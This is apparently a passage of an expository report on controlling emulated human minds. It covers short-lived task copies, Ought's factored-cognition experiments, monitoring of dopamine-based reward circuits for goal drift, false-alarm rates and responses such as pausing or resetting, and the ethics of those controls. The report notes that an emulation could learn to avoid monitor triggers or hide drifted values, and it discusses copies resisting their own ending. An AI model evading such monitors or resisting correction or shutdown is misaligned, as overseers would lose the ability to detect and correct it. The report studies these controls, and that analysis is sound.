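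The copy then needs a brief that covers the question, the records, the time available and what to do with doubtful cases. It should also include the fact that the copy will end, because a copy that works this out halfway through may spend the rest of its time thinking about it. If the continuing emulation writes the brief, any drift in its values can influence what the copy looks for.

The operator can limit what a copy reports as well as how long it runs. Hanson describes a "safe" that two spurs enter and that outputs only one bit, a yes or no. One emulation can use it to show another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". He also expects spurs to protect privacy in auditing, counselling and law enforcement. A client with a secret contract could let a copy of the accountant read it and report only whether the accounts treat it correctly. A copy can hardly persuade anyone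 with a one-bit answer, but if the answer is no, nobody outside learns what is wrong.

Finally, the operator decides what the continuing emulation may learn. It could see the full reports, just the answers, or nothing. Alexander describes an extreme case in which a "trunk" emulation spends every day on holiday. Each morning the operator makes a thousand copies of it, which work for 24 hours and then end. At any moment, 99.9 percent of the emulations are working. The reviewer can't change the trunk's values, but years of holiday might, and its skills would decline.

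### Drift through the continuing emulation

If the operator makes each day's copies from an emulation that keeps running, the copies inherit whatever has happened to it. Deleting them each evening doesn't prevent this. The operator could instead start every copy from the same tested state, but then the copies would gain nothing from the running emulation's experience.

Reports can also act as rewards. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, 54 rewards would bring the value of whatever preceded them to 99.7 percent of its maximum. An accountant working alone might wait days for 54 approvals, but one with 54 copies could read reports of 54 approvals in an afternoon. Reading about an approval presumably has less effect than receiving one, but the accountant may well regard the copies' successes as its own.

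Methods can drift even if no individual learns anything. If the accountant reuses the briefs that led to approved files and rewrites the rest, after a few months the briefs will suit the reviewer, even if nobody intended it. Shulman proposes using similar selection on a much larger scale to raise productivity. The operator would train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, build the next generation from the best and delete the others. This could also change what the emulations want. If the test was meant to measure accuracy but measured approval instead, the operator would be selecting for accountants who want approval.

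### What it costs to brief 54 copies

Suppose a job would take one worker W hours, each copy lasts T hours, and each needs b hours of briefing before it can start. The number of copies, n, is the following, rounded up:

n = W / (T − b)

The total subjective time is W + nb, where W is the working time, n is the number of copies and b is the briefing time per copy. If each copy runs for one hour and spends 15 minutes of it being briefed, it has 45 minutes to work. A 40-hour job then takes 54 copies and 53.5 subjective hours, about a third more than one worker would need. If no piece depends on another, all the copies can run side by side and finish within an hour.

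| Life of each copy | Copies needed | Total subjective time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 160 | 80 hours | 100% |
| 1 hour | 54 | 53.5 hours | 34% |
| 2 hours | 23 | 45.75 hours | 14% |
| 4 hours | 11 | 42.75 hours | 7% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 41.5 hours | 4% |

These totals leave out the time spent dividing the job and joining the pieces. If the continuing accountant spends five minutes writing each brief and five reading each report, 54 copies add nine hours. Hanson estimates, roughly, that copies like these cost a half to a third as much per hour as usual, so their 53.5 hours cost the same as 18 to 27 ordinary hours. Adding the accountant's nine hours at full price brings the total to 27 to 36, compared with 40 for doing the job alone. The firm saves between a tenth and a third, and another five minutes per piece would wipe out the smaller saving. As a safeguard, though, the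 arrangement cuts the accountant's own exposure to the job from 40 hours to nine.

Shulman's method of saving a new state would remove most of the briefing. If the accountant spends six of the 40 hours reading the files, and each copy then needs only a two-minute brief, the remaining 34 hours of work requires 36 copies. The total is 41.2 hours, not counting any time spent joining the copies' work. But all 36 copies start with whatever effect the six hours of reading had on the accountant.

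### People working in short turns

Nobody can yet try this with copies, but researchers have tried it with people who each saw only part of a problem. Ought (2018), a lab that wanted to use machine learning to support and automate deliberation, called the idea factored cognition. Ought hoped that people or programs could solve hard problems by splitting them into pieces so small that whoever worked on one piece needn't know about the rest.

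Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people used an app called Mosaic to split a question into smaller questions, split those again, and pass the answers back up. Most of the questions were reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and in most sessions participants had about 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or roughly 12 times as long, and the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was still confident that practised participants with more time could learn to solve such questions reliably. It concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting each piece to something like 400 characters in and out might work better. An operator could likewise give copies plenty of time and a short form to fill in.

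In Relay, another of Ought's experiments, people worked on a whole problem one after another. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle from the website Project Euler, then left notes and code for the next. By the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up. They had made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in all, and solved four of the puzzles.

This is weaker evidence against short turns than it seems, because many of the chains may have stopped too early. The puzzles received about seven attempts each on average, or 70 minutes, and 15 of them had fewer than five. A single player might have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some players also couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure came from dividing the work.

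Some players in the chains opened a ten-page document and spent most or all of their turn reading it. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line mistake in the code was still there at the end, probably because finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program. Players did better when someone had left them a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought found it useful for players to spend part of their turn planning the next player's turn, and to write tests for each part of the solution.

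Copies would avoid some of these problems, because they would have the same skills and would read notes by someone who thinks like them. They could also have an hour instead of ten minutes. They would still have to find each other's mistakes, and might be slower to suspect that there are any.

Ought (2020) later tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that they considered at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each assessed a single step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

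The experiment covered 49 claims and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so 69 percent of its verdicts were right. But Ought chose the settings for combining the judgments after seeing the results, and under two other settings accuracy was 59 and 55 percent. Requiring every step to pass also makes longer arguments more likely to be rejected, even when they are sound. If judges accept each sound step 80 percent of the time, a sound argument with four steps will pass only about 41 percent of the time.

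Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a list of its work on the subject, includes a 2022 tutorial on dividing tasks among language models instead of people.

### Work that resists division

Under one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps said that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading, but they didn't show that he was glad about the political statement in particular. He actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could only use quotations, and there was no passage to quote that would show the evidence was missing.

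Evidence spread thinly through a text also caused trouble. In another review, a paragraph about the heroine's bad days is clearly favourable to the film, although a reader couldn't learn much about the film's quality from any single sentence in it. A reviewer called some characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, but judges who saw only those words could easily think the characters were schoolchildren.

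An audit has the same difficulties. If each copy checks one month's payments, a bill the client paid in both March and April will look normal to both copies. Giving each copy one supplier instead would solve that. But neither division will help much with a manager whose explanations are each reasonable but hard to believe together.

Work is easier to divide among short-lived copies if someone can write each copy's brief before any of the work is done. That is easy for recalculating totals, or for translating the chapters of a manual if the translators agree on terms. It is much harder for a fraud investigation, where the second question depends on the answer to the first, or for a bug that could be anywhere in a program. Longer turns would help a little. A copy with an hour could read an entire film review and avoid most of the judges' mistakes, but it couldn't read ten years of a client's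 accounts.

### Whether a copy would keep its motives

A copy starts with the same motives as the continuing emulation, but some of those motives depend on having a future. If an accountant checks figures carefully in the hope of promotion, it has little reason to keep doing so once it learns that it is a copy with 45 minutes left. An accountant that cares about getting the figures right has as much reason as before. Most people work for both kinds of reason and may not know how much each contributes.

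How the copy regards the continuing emulation also matters. Hanson expects emulations to see a copy's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. Shulman compares it to waking with no memory of a night's carousing. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the traveller's successor remembers everything up to the journey, whereas the continuing emulation remembers nothing of the copy's last hour.

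Some sleeping pills put people in a similar position. In a passage quoted on a page called *amnesia*, the philosopher Derek Parfit recalls taking pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. During that half-hour, he writes, he was on a "psychological branch-line" that would soon end. This is some evidence that a person can be calm in that position, but Parfit also knew that he would wake up in the morning and have to live with anything he had done.

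Shulman argues that a person might accept ending for the sake of other things they value, like a soldier who is willing to die for her country. Such a soldier might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. He expects the best candidates for emulation to combine productivity with suitable values and views about identity. Alexander, discussing Hanson's forecast, similarly says that the emulations who volunteer for short tasks will be those who don't mind ending. Shulman adds that even a selfish emulation has a reason to make its future copies care about one another, since it cares about all of them equally. But that reason applies before the copying, and each copy has to keep caring afterwards, when it knows which one it is.

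Alexander also assumes that a copy who remembers only holidays would be cheerful enough to do a full day's work. The copy might just as easily feel cheated when it learned that it was the one who had to work this time.

Testers could run an experiment to find out whether copies work differently when told they will soon end. They could start two groups of copies from the same state, tell one group that they will end in an hour and the other that they will continue, and give both the same files with the same planted errors. With enough copies to average out random noise, any difference in how many errors the groups catch would come from what the testers told them. To avoid lying to the second group, the testers would have to keep those copies running, at least slowly. Even then, an emulation used to making short-lived copies of itself might not believe that it would continue.

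## Watching reward circuits for signs of changing goals

Freezing, resets and short-lived copies limit what an emulation can learn or keep. Monitoring does not restrict learning, but alerts the operator when activity in the emulation's reward circuits suggests that its goals are shifting. This helps only if that activity is a good indicator of its goals and the operator has a sensible way to respond.

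### What a monitor could read

The reward prediction error, the most obvious signal to record, fades as learning succeeds. With the learning rate used earlier, the error at the emulated accountant's fifty-first approval is less than 1 percent of the error at the first. A monitor that looked only for strong responses to approval would stop detecting them just as the accountant's attachment to approval reached full strength.

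The values attached to cues are a better target, but the monitor would have to infer them because no brain stores them as a list of numbers. It could, for example, show the accountant a cue without warning and measure how the dopamine neurons respond. If the reviewer's name appears on the screen when nothing of value is happening, the prediction error should be γV, where V is the value of the name, so dividing the error by γ gives the value. A weekly test with the names of the reviewer, a client and an old friend would show which name's value was rising. It would be best to test a copy, because a cue loses a little value when it appears without its usual reward.

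An operator could also compare this week's saved state with last week's and list every connection that changed. The list would be enormous, and most of the changes would be harmless, since even learning a client's name changes connections. Checking only connections onto the striatum would shorten the list. But if one of those connections had strengthened from 0.40 to 0.44, the operator would still need to find out which situations activate it to interpret the change.

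Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on the brain's principles, doubts that this kind of reading can keep up. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he points out that people might eventually understand any one entry in such a system's model of the world, but there would be millions of them. People might never be able to analyze some of them, such as the thousands of unspoken tricks a charismatic salesperson has picked up. The system would also keep learning, so its owners would have to keep pausing it to inspect it again, and a less careful firm would overtake them.

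The argument about pausing is weaker for emulations, because analysts can study a saved state while the emulation keeps working. But if the analysis takes a week and the emulation runs at 100 times human speed, the results will describe the emulation as it was almost two subjective years earlier. The number of entries is a harder problem, so monitoring is more realistic if the operator has a few specific worries, such as a growing desire for approval, than if the aim is to understand everything the emulation wants.

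### Running the same day twice

Researchers can measure chemicals in a living human brain only where surgery allows them to place an electrode. *Noradrenaline tracks emotional modulation of attention in human amygdala* notes that early recordings of this kind came only from the basal ganglia, the group of deep regions that includes the striatum, because surgeons were already operating there. In an emulation, an operator could record every modelled neuron and connection at once, for the emulation's whole life, without disturbing it. The recording would also expose thoughts the emulated person never chose to share, which raises a question of mental privacy.

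The operator can also run an experiment on an emulated mind that is impossible with a person. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on Wednesday, and the operator suspects that the reviewer's lavish praise on Tuesday caused it. The operator can start copies from Monday night's saved state and replay Tuesday, giving some copies the praise and the others a plain acknowledgement. On their Wednesday, all the copies get the same file with the same awkward finding.

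One pair of copies would prove little, because a small difference in the morning can lead to very different conduct by the afternoon. The operator would need many copies of each kind, with different random noise. If there were 200 of each, and 80 percent of the praised copies reported the finding compared with 90 percent of the others, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error, which would be good evidence that the praise had changed the accountant's conduct. It would not show whether the accountant now wanted approval for its own sake or had merely concluded that this reviewer dislikes awkward findings.

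The operator could find out by giving some of the copies the earlier drift test, telling them that the reviewer approves files at random. The continuing accountant would never know about the test. But nobody can try any of this until someone builds an emulation that learns, and each of the 400 copies would have to live through the day.

### Dopamine and serotonin in awake patients

The best human evidence comes from people having electrodes implanted to treat Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, a condition that makes the limbs shake during movement. Surgeons keep these patients awake for part of the operation. Researchers can briefly place a carbon fibre in the brain and sweep its voltage up and down ten times a second. The current depends on which chemicals are nearby, and a program trained on solutions of known concentration uses it to estimate dopamine and serotonin levels.

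In 2016, Kenneth Kishida and colleagues reported in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* on 17 Parkinson's patients who played an investment game during surgery. Dopamine in the striatum reflected both the reward prediction error and a second error, based on how much better or worse things could have gone. Suppose a player with $100 bets $20 and the market rises by 10 percent. The player gains $2 but would have gained $10 by betting everything, and the missed $8 would reduce the dopamine response. A monitor that interpreted the weak response as indifference to money would be wrong. Why missed gains have this effect is unsettled. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* proposes that the signal about missed gains comes from a partner system that predicts unpleasant events.

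Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, showed how much the interpretation of a dopamine recording depends on the learning rule used to analyse it. Three patients with essential tremor chose between options that could win or lose them a dollar. When the researchers used a standard learning rule and pooled all the trials, dopamine did not reliably distinguish 640 better-than-expected moments from 524 worse-than-expected ones. When they used a rule that learns about rewards and punishments separately, dopamine distinguished good surprises from bad ones about 200 to 300 milliseconds afterwards on trials with possible gains, and at 400 to 600 milliseconds on trials with possible losses. On the trials with possible losses, dopamine was lower when the punishment was worse than expected.

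The separate rule also fitted the choices of 42 healthy volunteers better, which makes it more credible than results from three patients alone could. The work later appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Research Shows Human Behavior Guided by Fast Changes in Dopamine Levels* (2023). An operator who had a perfect recording but used the standard rule could still have concluded that the accountant's dopamine carried no information about losses.

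Social games come closer to the accountant's situation. Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, recorded four Parkinson's patients during two operations each. Their electrode was in the substantia nigra, which contains dopamine neurons and also carries signals out of the basal ganglia. The patients heard offers to split $20, and if they rejected an offer, both sides got nothing. They accepted 75 percent of offers they believed came from a computer but only 50 percent of those they believed came from people. Dopamine was higher overall with human partners, and it rose or fell with the change from the previous offer. Serotonin followed the size of the current offer. Neither differed between offers the patients went on to accept and those they rejected, so a monitor with only these readings could have learned something about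 the offer and the partner, but not whether the patient would accept.

In the largest of the recent experiments, described in *Caudate serotonin signaling during social exchange distinguishes essential tremor and Parkinson's disease*, Hartle, Kishida and colleagues had 12 patients with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor play a similar game. When an offer beat expectations, dopamine rose and serotonin fell in the tremor patients. The Parkinson's patients showed no such pattern, though the difference between the groups was statistically clear only for serotonin. Yet both groups rejected bad offers about equally often and reported similar feelings about them. Because similar behavior and reported feelings can accompany quite different chemistry, a monitor would need to learn what is normal for each emulation instead of relying on an average person. Even the average is uncertain,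 since researchers can't make these recordings in healthy people.

### When drugs change what people pursue

Reward signals are worth watching because changes in them can affect what people want. The strongest evidence for this comes from dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease to make up for some of the lost dopamine. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* dates the first reports of pathological gambling in patients on dopamine treatment to 2000. It puts the rate of gambling problems at 1.7 to 6.1 percent among people with Parkinson's and 0.9 to 2.5 percent over a lifetime in the general public. The difference is more striking because people with the disease have a reputation for being cautious, punctual and uninterested in novelty.

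Gambling is only one of the possible changes. In *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45 percent of patients reported at least one impulse-control behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of patients reporting it |
|---|---|
| Binge eating | 23.2% |
| Compulsive shopping | 15.1% |
| Excessive absorption in hobbies | 14.7% |
| Hypersexuality | 11.7% |
| Compulsive use of Parkinson's medication | 9.4% |
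| Pathological gambling | 4.2% |

All of these were more common among people taking agonists than among those who had never taken them, and most were also more common than among people who had stopped. The second comparison suggests that the changes can fade after people stop taking the drug, though people who stop may differ in other ways. Changing the dopamine treatment is also one of the main ways doctors manage the gambling, according to *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* (Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues, 2014).

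Estimates of how often these disorders occur vary widely. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients in Shanghai*, interviewed 217 patients at one clinic, had a specialist confirm the possible cases, and found nine, or about 4 percent. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, give a range of 2.6 to 34.8 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from whether researchers count reported behaviours or diagnosed disorders.

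One plausible mechanism is that the drugs upset the balance between learning from good and bad surprises. A disappointment normally causes a dip in dopamine, and a drug that keeps stimulating the receptors could hide the dip. Suppose a bet pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the learner uses a rate of α₊ for good surprises and α₋ for bad ones. Its estimate of the bet's value settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

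V = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

If p is 0.4 and the two rates are equal, V settles at the correct value, 0.4. If good surprises count four times as much as bad ones, V settles at about 0.73. A bet that costs 0.5 then looks profitable, although it loses 0.1 on average.

A monitor might be able to catch this. A well-calibrated learner's errors average zero once learning has settled, but the gambler's would average about −0.33, because the gambler is repeatedly disappointed and never lowers the expectation enough. Steady disappointment without any loss of interest would be a reason to investigate. Something similar could happen without any drug if an emulation's programmers set its normal dopamine level slightly too high.

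These patients show that altered reward signalling can change what someone pursues, but not that it changes their considered values. Pirritano and colleagues quote a definition of gambling disorder as "the failure to resist gambling impulses" despite severe consequences, and someone who fails to resist an impulse may still disown it. Most people who take agonists don't become gamblers, and those who do are more likely to have a history of depression or of alcohol or drug abuse, so a change in the signal doesn't determine what the person will want.

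### Stimulation that responds to craving

A few patients already have a device that monitors a reward region and responds to what it detects. In *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022) implanted electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for reward, on both sides of the brain in two women aged 45 and 56. Both had severe obesity and binge eating disorder and had regained weight after a gastric bypass.

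For the first six months, the device only recorded. In the clinic, the researchers provoked a low mood and offered each woman a buffet of her favourite foods. In the two seconds before a bite, slow rhythms of 2 to 8 cycles a second grew stronger on the left side, by 2.4 decibels in one woman and 5.6 in the other. The increases before bites of an ordinary meal were only 0.6 and 0.3 decibels. At home, the women swiped a magnet over the device when they felt a craving that came with loss of control. Slow activity in the preceding minute was generally higher than during ordinary hunger, though one woman showed no difference on the right side.

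The researchers then set the device to deliver a short burst of stimulation whenever it detected the slow rhythm on both sides. After six months, the two women reported 80 and 87 percent fewer episodes of uncontrolled eating. They had lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms, and one no longer met the criteria for the disorder. In *Aberrant impulse control circuitry in obesity*, a participant with similar stimulation went from an average of 12 episodes a week to five within 12 weeks. These results are promising, but they come from very few people, who counted their own episodes. Shivacharan and colleagues didn't control for changes in diet or lifestyle, and both women said they had started making healthier choices. *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes plans for six participants in all.

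The detector also went off outside reported episodes. Slow activity was above its usual level in about three-quarters of detections during reported episodes, but also in 63 percent of one woman's detections in routine waking recordings and 46 percent of the other's. The rhythm also appears in normal sleep, so the researchers switched off stimulation between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Looking beyond a single region might improve detection. Rolle, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Accumbens connectivity during deep-brain stimulation differentiates loss of control*, used the connections between the accumbens and other regions to distinguish loss of control from ordinary states.

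Monitoring an emulation for changed goals would be harder than what this device does. The women knew what they wanted to stop, and the researchers used their magnet swipes to identify which recordings mattered. An emulated accountant whose values had drifted might see nothing wrong and report nothing. Cravings also last for minutes and recur several times a week, which gives a detector plenty of examples to learn from, whereas a shift in values might happen only once, over months.

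### From a signal to a goal

The same reward-circuit activity can accompany different aims. Two accountants might show identical dopamine responses to an approved file, one because it means the figures are right and the other because it means the reviewer is pleased. Passively recording their responses to approved files won't distinguish them. But if the reviewer approves a file that both accountants know is wrong, the one who cares about accuracy should be less pleased. Monitoring for goals therefore has to include situations in which different goals would produce different responses, which makes it partly a behavioural test.

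Reward circuits also respond to things that have little to do with reward. Bang, Kishida and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making*, had five patients judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. In three of them, serotonin rose when the motion was hard to make out and fell when it was clear. In another patient, whose electrode was in a part of the striatum more involved in movement, both dopamine and serotonin followed the timing of the decision. *Sub-second and multi-second dopamine dynamics underlie variability in human time perception* links brief dopamine signals to underestimating how long something lasted. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, adds novelty, movement, vigour and motivation to the list. So if the accountant's dopamine changed in March,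 the cause might be a new goal, a new chair, harder files or a faster pace of work.

The dopamine signal depends partly on other parts of the brain. Dopamine neurons need an expectation in order to respond to a surprise, and *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that in rats these expectations depend partly on the hippocampus. A new memory about the reviewer could therefore change the accountant's dopamine response without any change in what the accountant cares about.

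A considered change of mind might leave hardly any trace in these circuits. The woman who gave up meat after months of argument may crave bacon as much as before, and its smell may produce the same response in her striatum. Her new commitment presumably lies in memories, beliefs and plans that involve the cortex, which a monitor of reward circuits would miss. This is an advantage if the operator wants to leave honest changes of mind alone. But the monitor might also miss a change if an employer used arguments rather than rewards to talk the accountant into a bad principle.

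Byrnes holds that all human desires, including those for justice and compassion, come directly or indirectly from innate drives centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Even if he is right, watching those drives would not solve the problem. The woman's innate drives were probably the same before and after she gave up meat, but her understanding of the animals had changed. Byrnes places that kind of learning largely in the cortex.

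### Why most alarms could be false

Even a monitor that reads goals quite well could raise mostly false alarms, because harmful shifts should be rare. Suppose one occurs in every 1,000 days of monitoring. The monitor detects 95 percent of them, and it also raises an alarm on 2 percent of the days when nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 days there are 100 harmful shifts, of which it catches 95. On the other 99,900 days it raises 1,998 false alarms. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5 percent. In general, if p is the chance of a harmful shift on a given day, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

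dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

| Harmful shifts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 days | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 days | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 days | 95% | 0.2% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 days | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 days | 95% | 2% | 0.5% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make each alarm about seven times as likely to be real, while perfect detection would barely improve that likelihood. An operator with 100 emulations and the original monitor would get about two false alarms a day, and might soon stop taking alarms seriously.

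A follow-up test can weed out many false alarms. If it is as accurate as the monitor and makes unrelated mistakes, about 69 percent of the alarms it confirms will be real, though the two together will catch only about 90 percent of harmful shifts. But it is hard to find a test whose mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. Another program reading the same dopamine neurons would probably raise a false alarm over the same new chair. Watching how copies handle an awkward file is a better test because it relies on their behavior instead of the signal that set off the alarm.

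All these rates are invented. To measure them, an operator would need many known cases of harmful drift, and the surest way to get those would be to corrupt copies on purpose. Counting shifts by the day also simplifies the problem, because a goal that changes over six months might never look suspicious on any one day. Comparing the emulation with the original would detect slow drift, as it would for a replacement state, but here it would also pick up six months of ordinary learning.

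### What to do after an alarm

The operator's options range from a conversation to erasing months of the emulation's life.

| Response | What it can do | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the emulation | Turn up an innocent explanation | A few minutes, and some of its trust |
| Test a copy | Show whether its conduct has changed | Computing time, and whatever the copy goes through |
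| Pause | Prevent further harm during an investigation | Missed deadlines, and time lost with people outside |
| Freeze | Stop further learning while work goes on | New memories and skills until the freeze ends |
| Reset | Remove the shift, if the saved state predates it | Everything learned since the saved state |

Asking the accountant about an alarm takes little effort, and many alarms will have an ordinary explanation, such as a new client the accountant enjoys working with. But like the amnesic patients who picked up preferences without knowing why, the accountant may sincerely give the wrong reason. Repeated questions also reveal what triggers the monitor, and an accountant who wanted to avoid trouble could learn to avoid those triggers.

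Testing a copy is usually the best next step, because it gives independent evidence and the continuing emulation loses nothing. Pausing the emulation also makes sense when it controls something dangerous or could do damage before the results arrive. A paused emulation doesn't experience the wait, but it may be upset about missing events such as a friend's wedding.

Freezing learning is of limited use here because it would preserve any harmful shift that had already happened and prevent the accountant from unlearning it. It makes sense as a response to an alarm mainly when a shift is at an early stage and the work can't wait. The operator could also damp the reward signal whenever a suspicious pattern appeared, as in the eating trial, but each false alarm would then spoil an ordinary pleasure.

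Resetting is most wasteful when the alarm is false. In the example, the monitor raises an alarm on about 2.1 percent of days, so an operator who reset the accountant after every alarm would do so about every 48 days. Nearly all of these resets would be unnecessary, and their timing would be close to random. Automatic resets also favour drift that the monitor misses, because the version of the accountant that lasts longest will be one that never sets off an alarm, either because it hasn't drifted or because it has drifted in a way the monitor can't detect.

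If the operator investigates first and resets rarely, the accountant keeps its memories of clients and goes on getting better at the job, which none of the other three safeguards allows to the same degree. But the accountant also stays exposed to everything that could change its values. The monitor doesn't block any of it and can raise an alarm only after something has started to change, by which time the accountant may already have hidden a loss. The faster the emulation runs, the more it can do before an analyst reads the alarm. Pausing the emulation automatically at each alarm would prevent this, but it would also stop the accountant's work about once every seven subjective weeks, usually for no good reason.

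## Judging whether the controls wrong the emulated person

An operator who freezes, resets, copies or monitors an emulation may wrong it as well as make it less useful. If the emulated accountant can suffer and has its own interests, erasing a month of its life or reading its thoughts might wrong it, even if the audits improve.

### The case of Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation named Emma around 2080. OpenMind combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so Emma starts as an incoherent average of many people. After the equivalent of millions of years of adjustment, she can think clearly. OpenMind then tests her values in staged situations, some of which convince her that she has escaped into the real world. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, alters her and tests her again.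 Even when she behaves well, it regularly erases her memory so that she has no time to plan against it.

To make her productive, OpenMind also rolls her back to earlier states before her performance declines. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. For research, it lets her divide a problem among copies that exist only long enough to solve their parts.

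Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in ten ways: by creating her, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her and denying her a political voice. They criticize the whole process of alignment, which means giving an AI system goals that fit human ones, and set aside other approaches to safety, such as limiting what a system can do. They claim that anyone who treats an emulation this way has to avoid each wrong or justify it, and that there may be further wrongs nobody has thought of. They do not say that ethical alignment is impossible.

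Six of the ten items on their list bear directly on controls over learning. The matching below is this report's own application of the list.

| Practice | Wrongs it risks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Stunting | It stops the emulation from developing, usually for someone else's benefit |
| Resetting | Destruction, brainwashing | It erases recent experience and any convictions that came with it |
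| Short-lived copies | Destruction, exploitation | Copies end when their work does, and may get nothing for it |
| Monitoring | Surveillance | It exposes thoughts the emulation never chose to share |
| Testing saved states and copies | Deception | Staged situations work only if the emulation believes them |

Whether a reset amounts to brainwashing depends on what prompts it. When Emma starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. A reset every Friday evening is different because it erases everything the accountant learned that week, whether or not its employer would object to it. A reset after an alarm is closer to what OpenMind does, especially if the accountant set off the alarm by deciding that its employer was mistreating it. Both kinds of reset at least return the accountant to values it once held, whereas OpenMind shapes Emma's values to its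 own specifications.

Some people might even want this. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims, includes protecting a person's ideals from corruption and temptation as one benefit of being able to modify minds. An accountant who values honesty and is wary of the reviewer's praise could welcome the Friday reset.

Some of the deception is also avoidable. A copy started from an old saved state will think it is still the day of the save, but one line in its brief can correct that. Before the scan, the accountant could agree to unannounced tests, much as shop assistants accept that some customers may be inspectors. Tests that make a copy grieve are harder to excuse, as when OpenMind puts Emma through betrayal and bereavement to see whether she keeps her values.

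The controls can wrong an emulation only if it has interests. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least even odds that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. They argue that even a 1 percent chance would require justification, because nobody lets an airline or a drinks company impose risks anywhere near that high. Some philosophers think consciousness requires biology. In a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, 22 percent of philosophers of mind rejected or leaned against consciousness in future AI systems, while 50 percent accepted it or leaned that way.

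### A death or a forgotten hour

Resetting the accountant on Friday to Monday's saved state ends the version that lived through the week, and deleting a one-hour copy ends that copy. In both cases, nobody continues from the lost experience, and the version that remains branched off before it began. Bradley and Saad suggest that a person might survive having their memory erased but not having their whole copy deleted. This distinction is doubtful for emulations, because erasing a week of memories in place and loading Monday's saved state can produce exactly the same mind.

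Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is a relation between mental states, which he called Relation R, rather than identity itself. The definition Shulman quotes has two parts. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as that between an experience and a later memory of it. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being eight, but she remembers being 60, at 60 she remembered being 40, and so on back to eight. Connectedness comes in degrees, so on this view a person can lose part of what matters without losing all of it.

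By the end of its hour, a copy shares nearly all its memories, plans and traits with the continuing accountant. But they are alike because they have a common past, and nothing in the accountant's mind comes from the copy's last hour except what the copy reported. Parfit considered a similar case, in which a traveller on Earth has a few days to live and an exact replica has already woken on Mars. He concluded that the traveller's prospects were about as good as ordinary survival. If he was right, the copy's prospects should be at least as good, since it overlaps with the accountant for only an hour.

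Shulman's comparison with a forgotten night of drinking, which he credits to an early essay by Hanson, draws on the same idea. It fits a reset fairly well but a parallel copy less well, because only one person is awake during the night out, while the copy and the accountant are awake at the same time and could talk to each other. If the copy begged the accountant not to let it end, it would be odd for the accountant to reply that the copy was only going to forget something.

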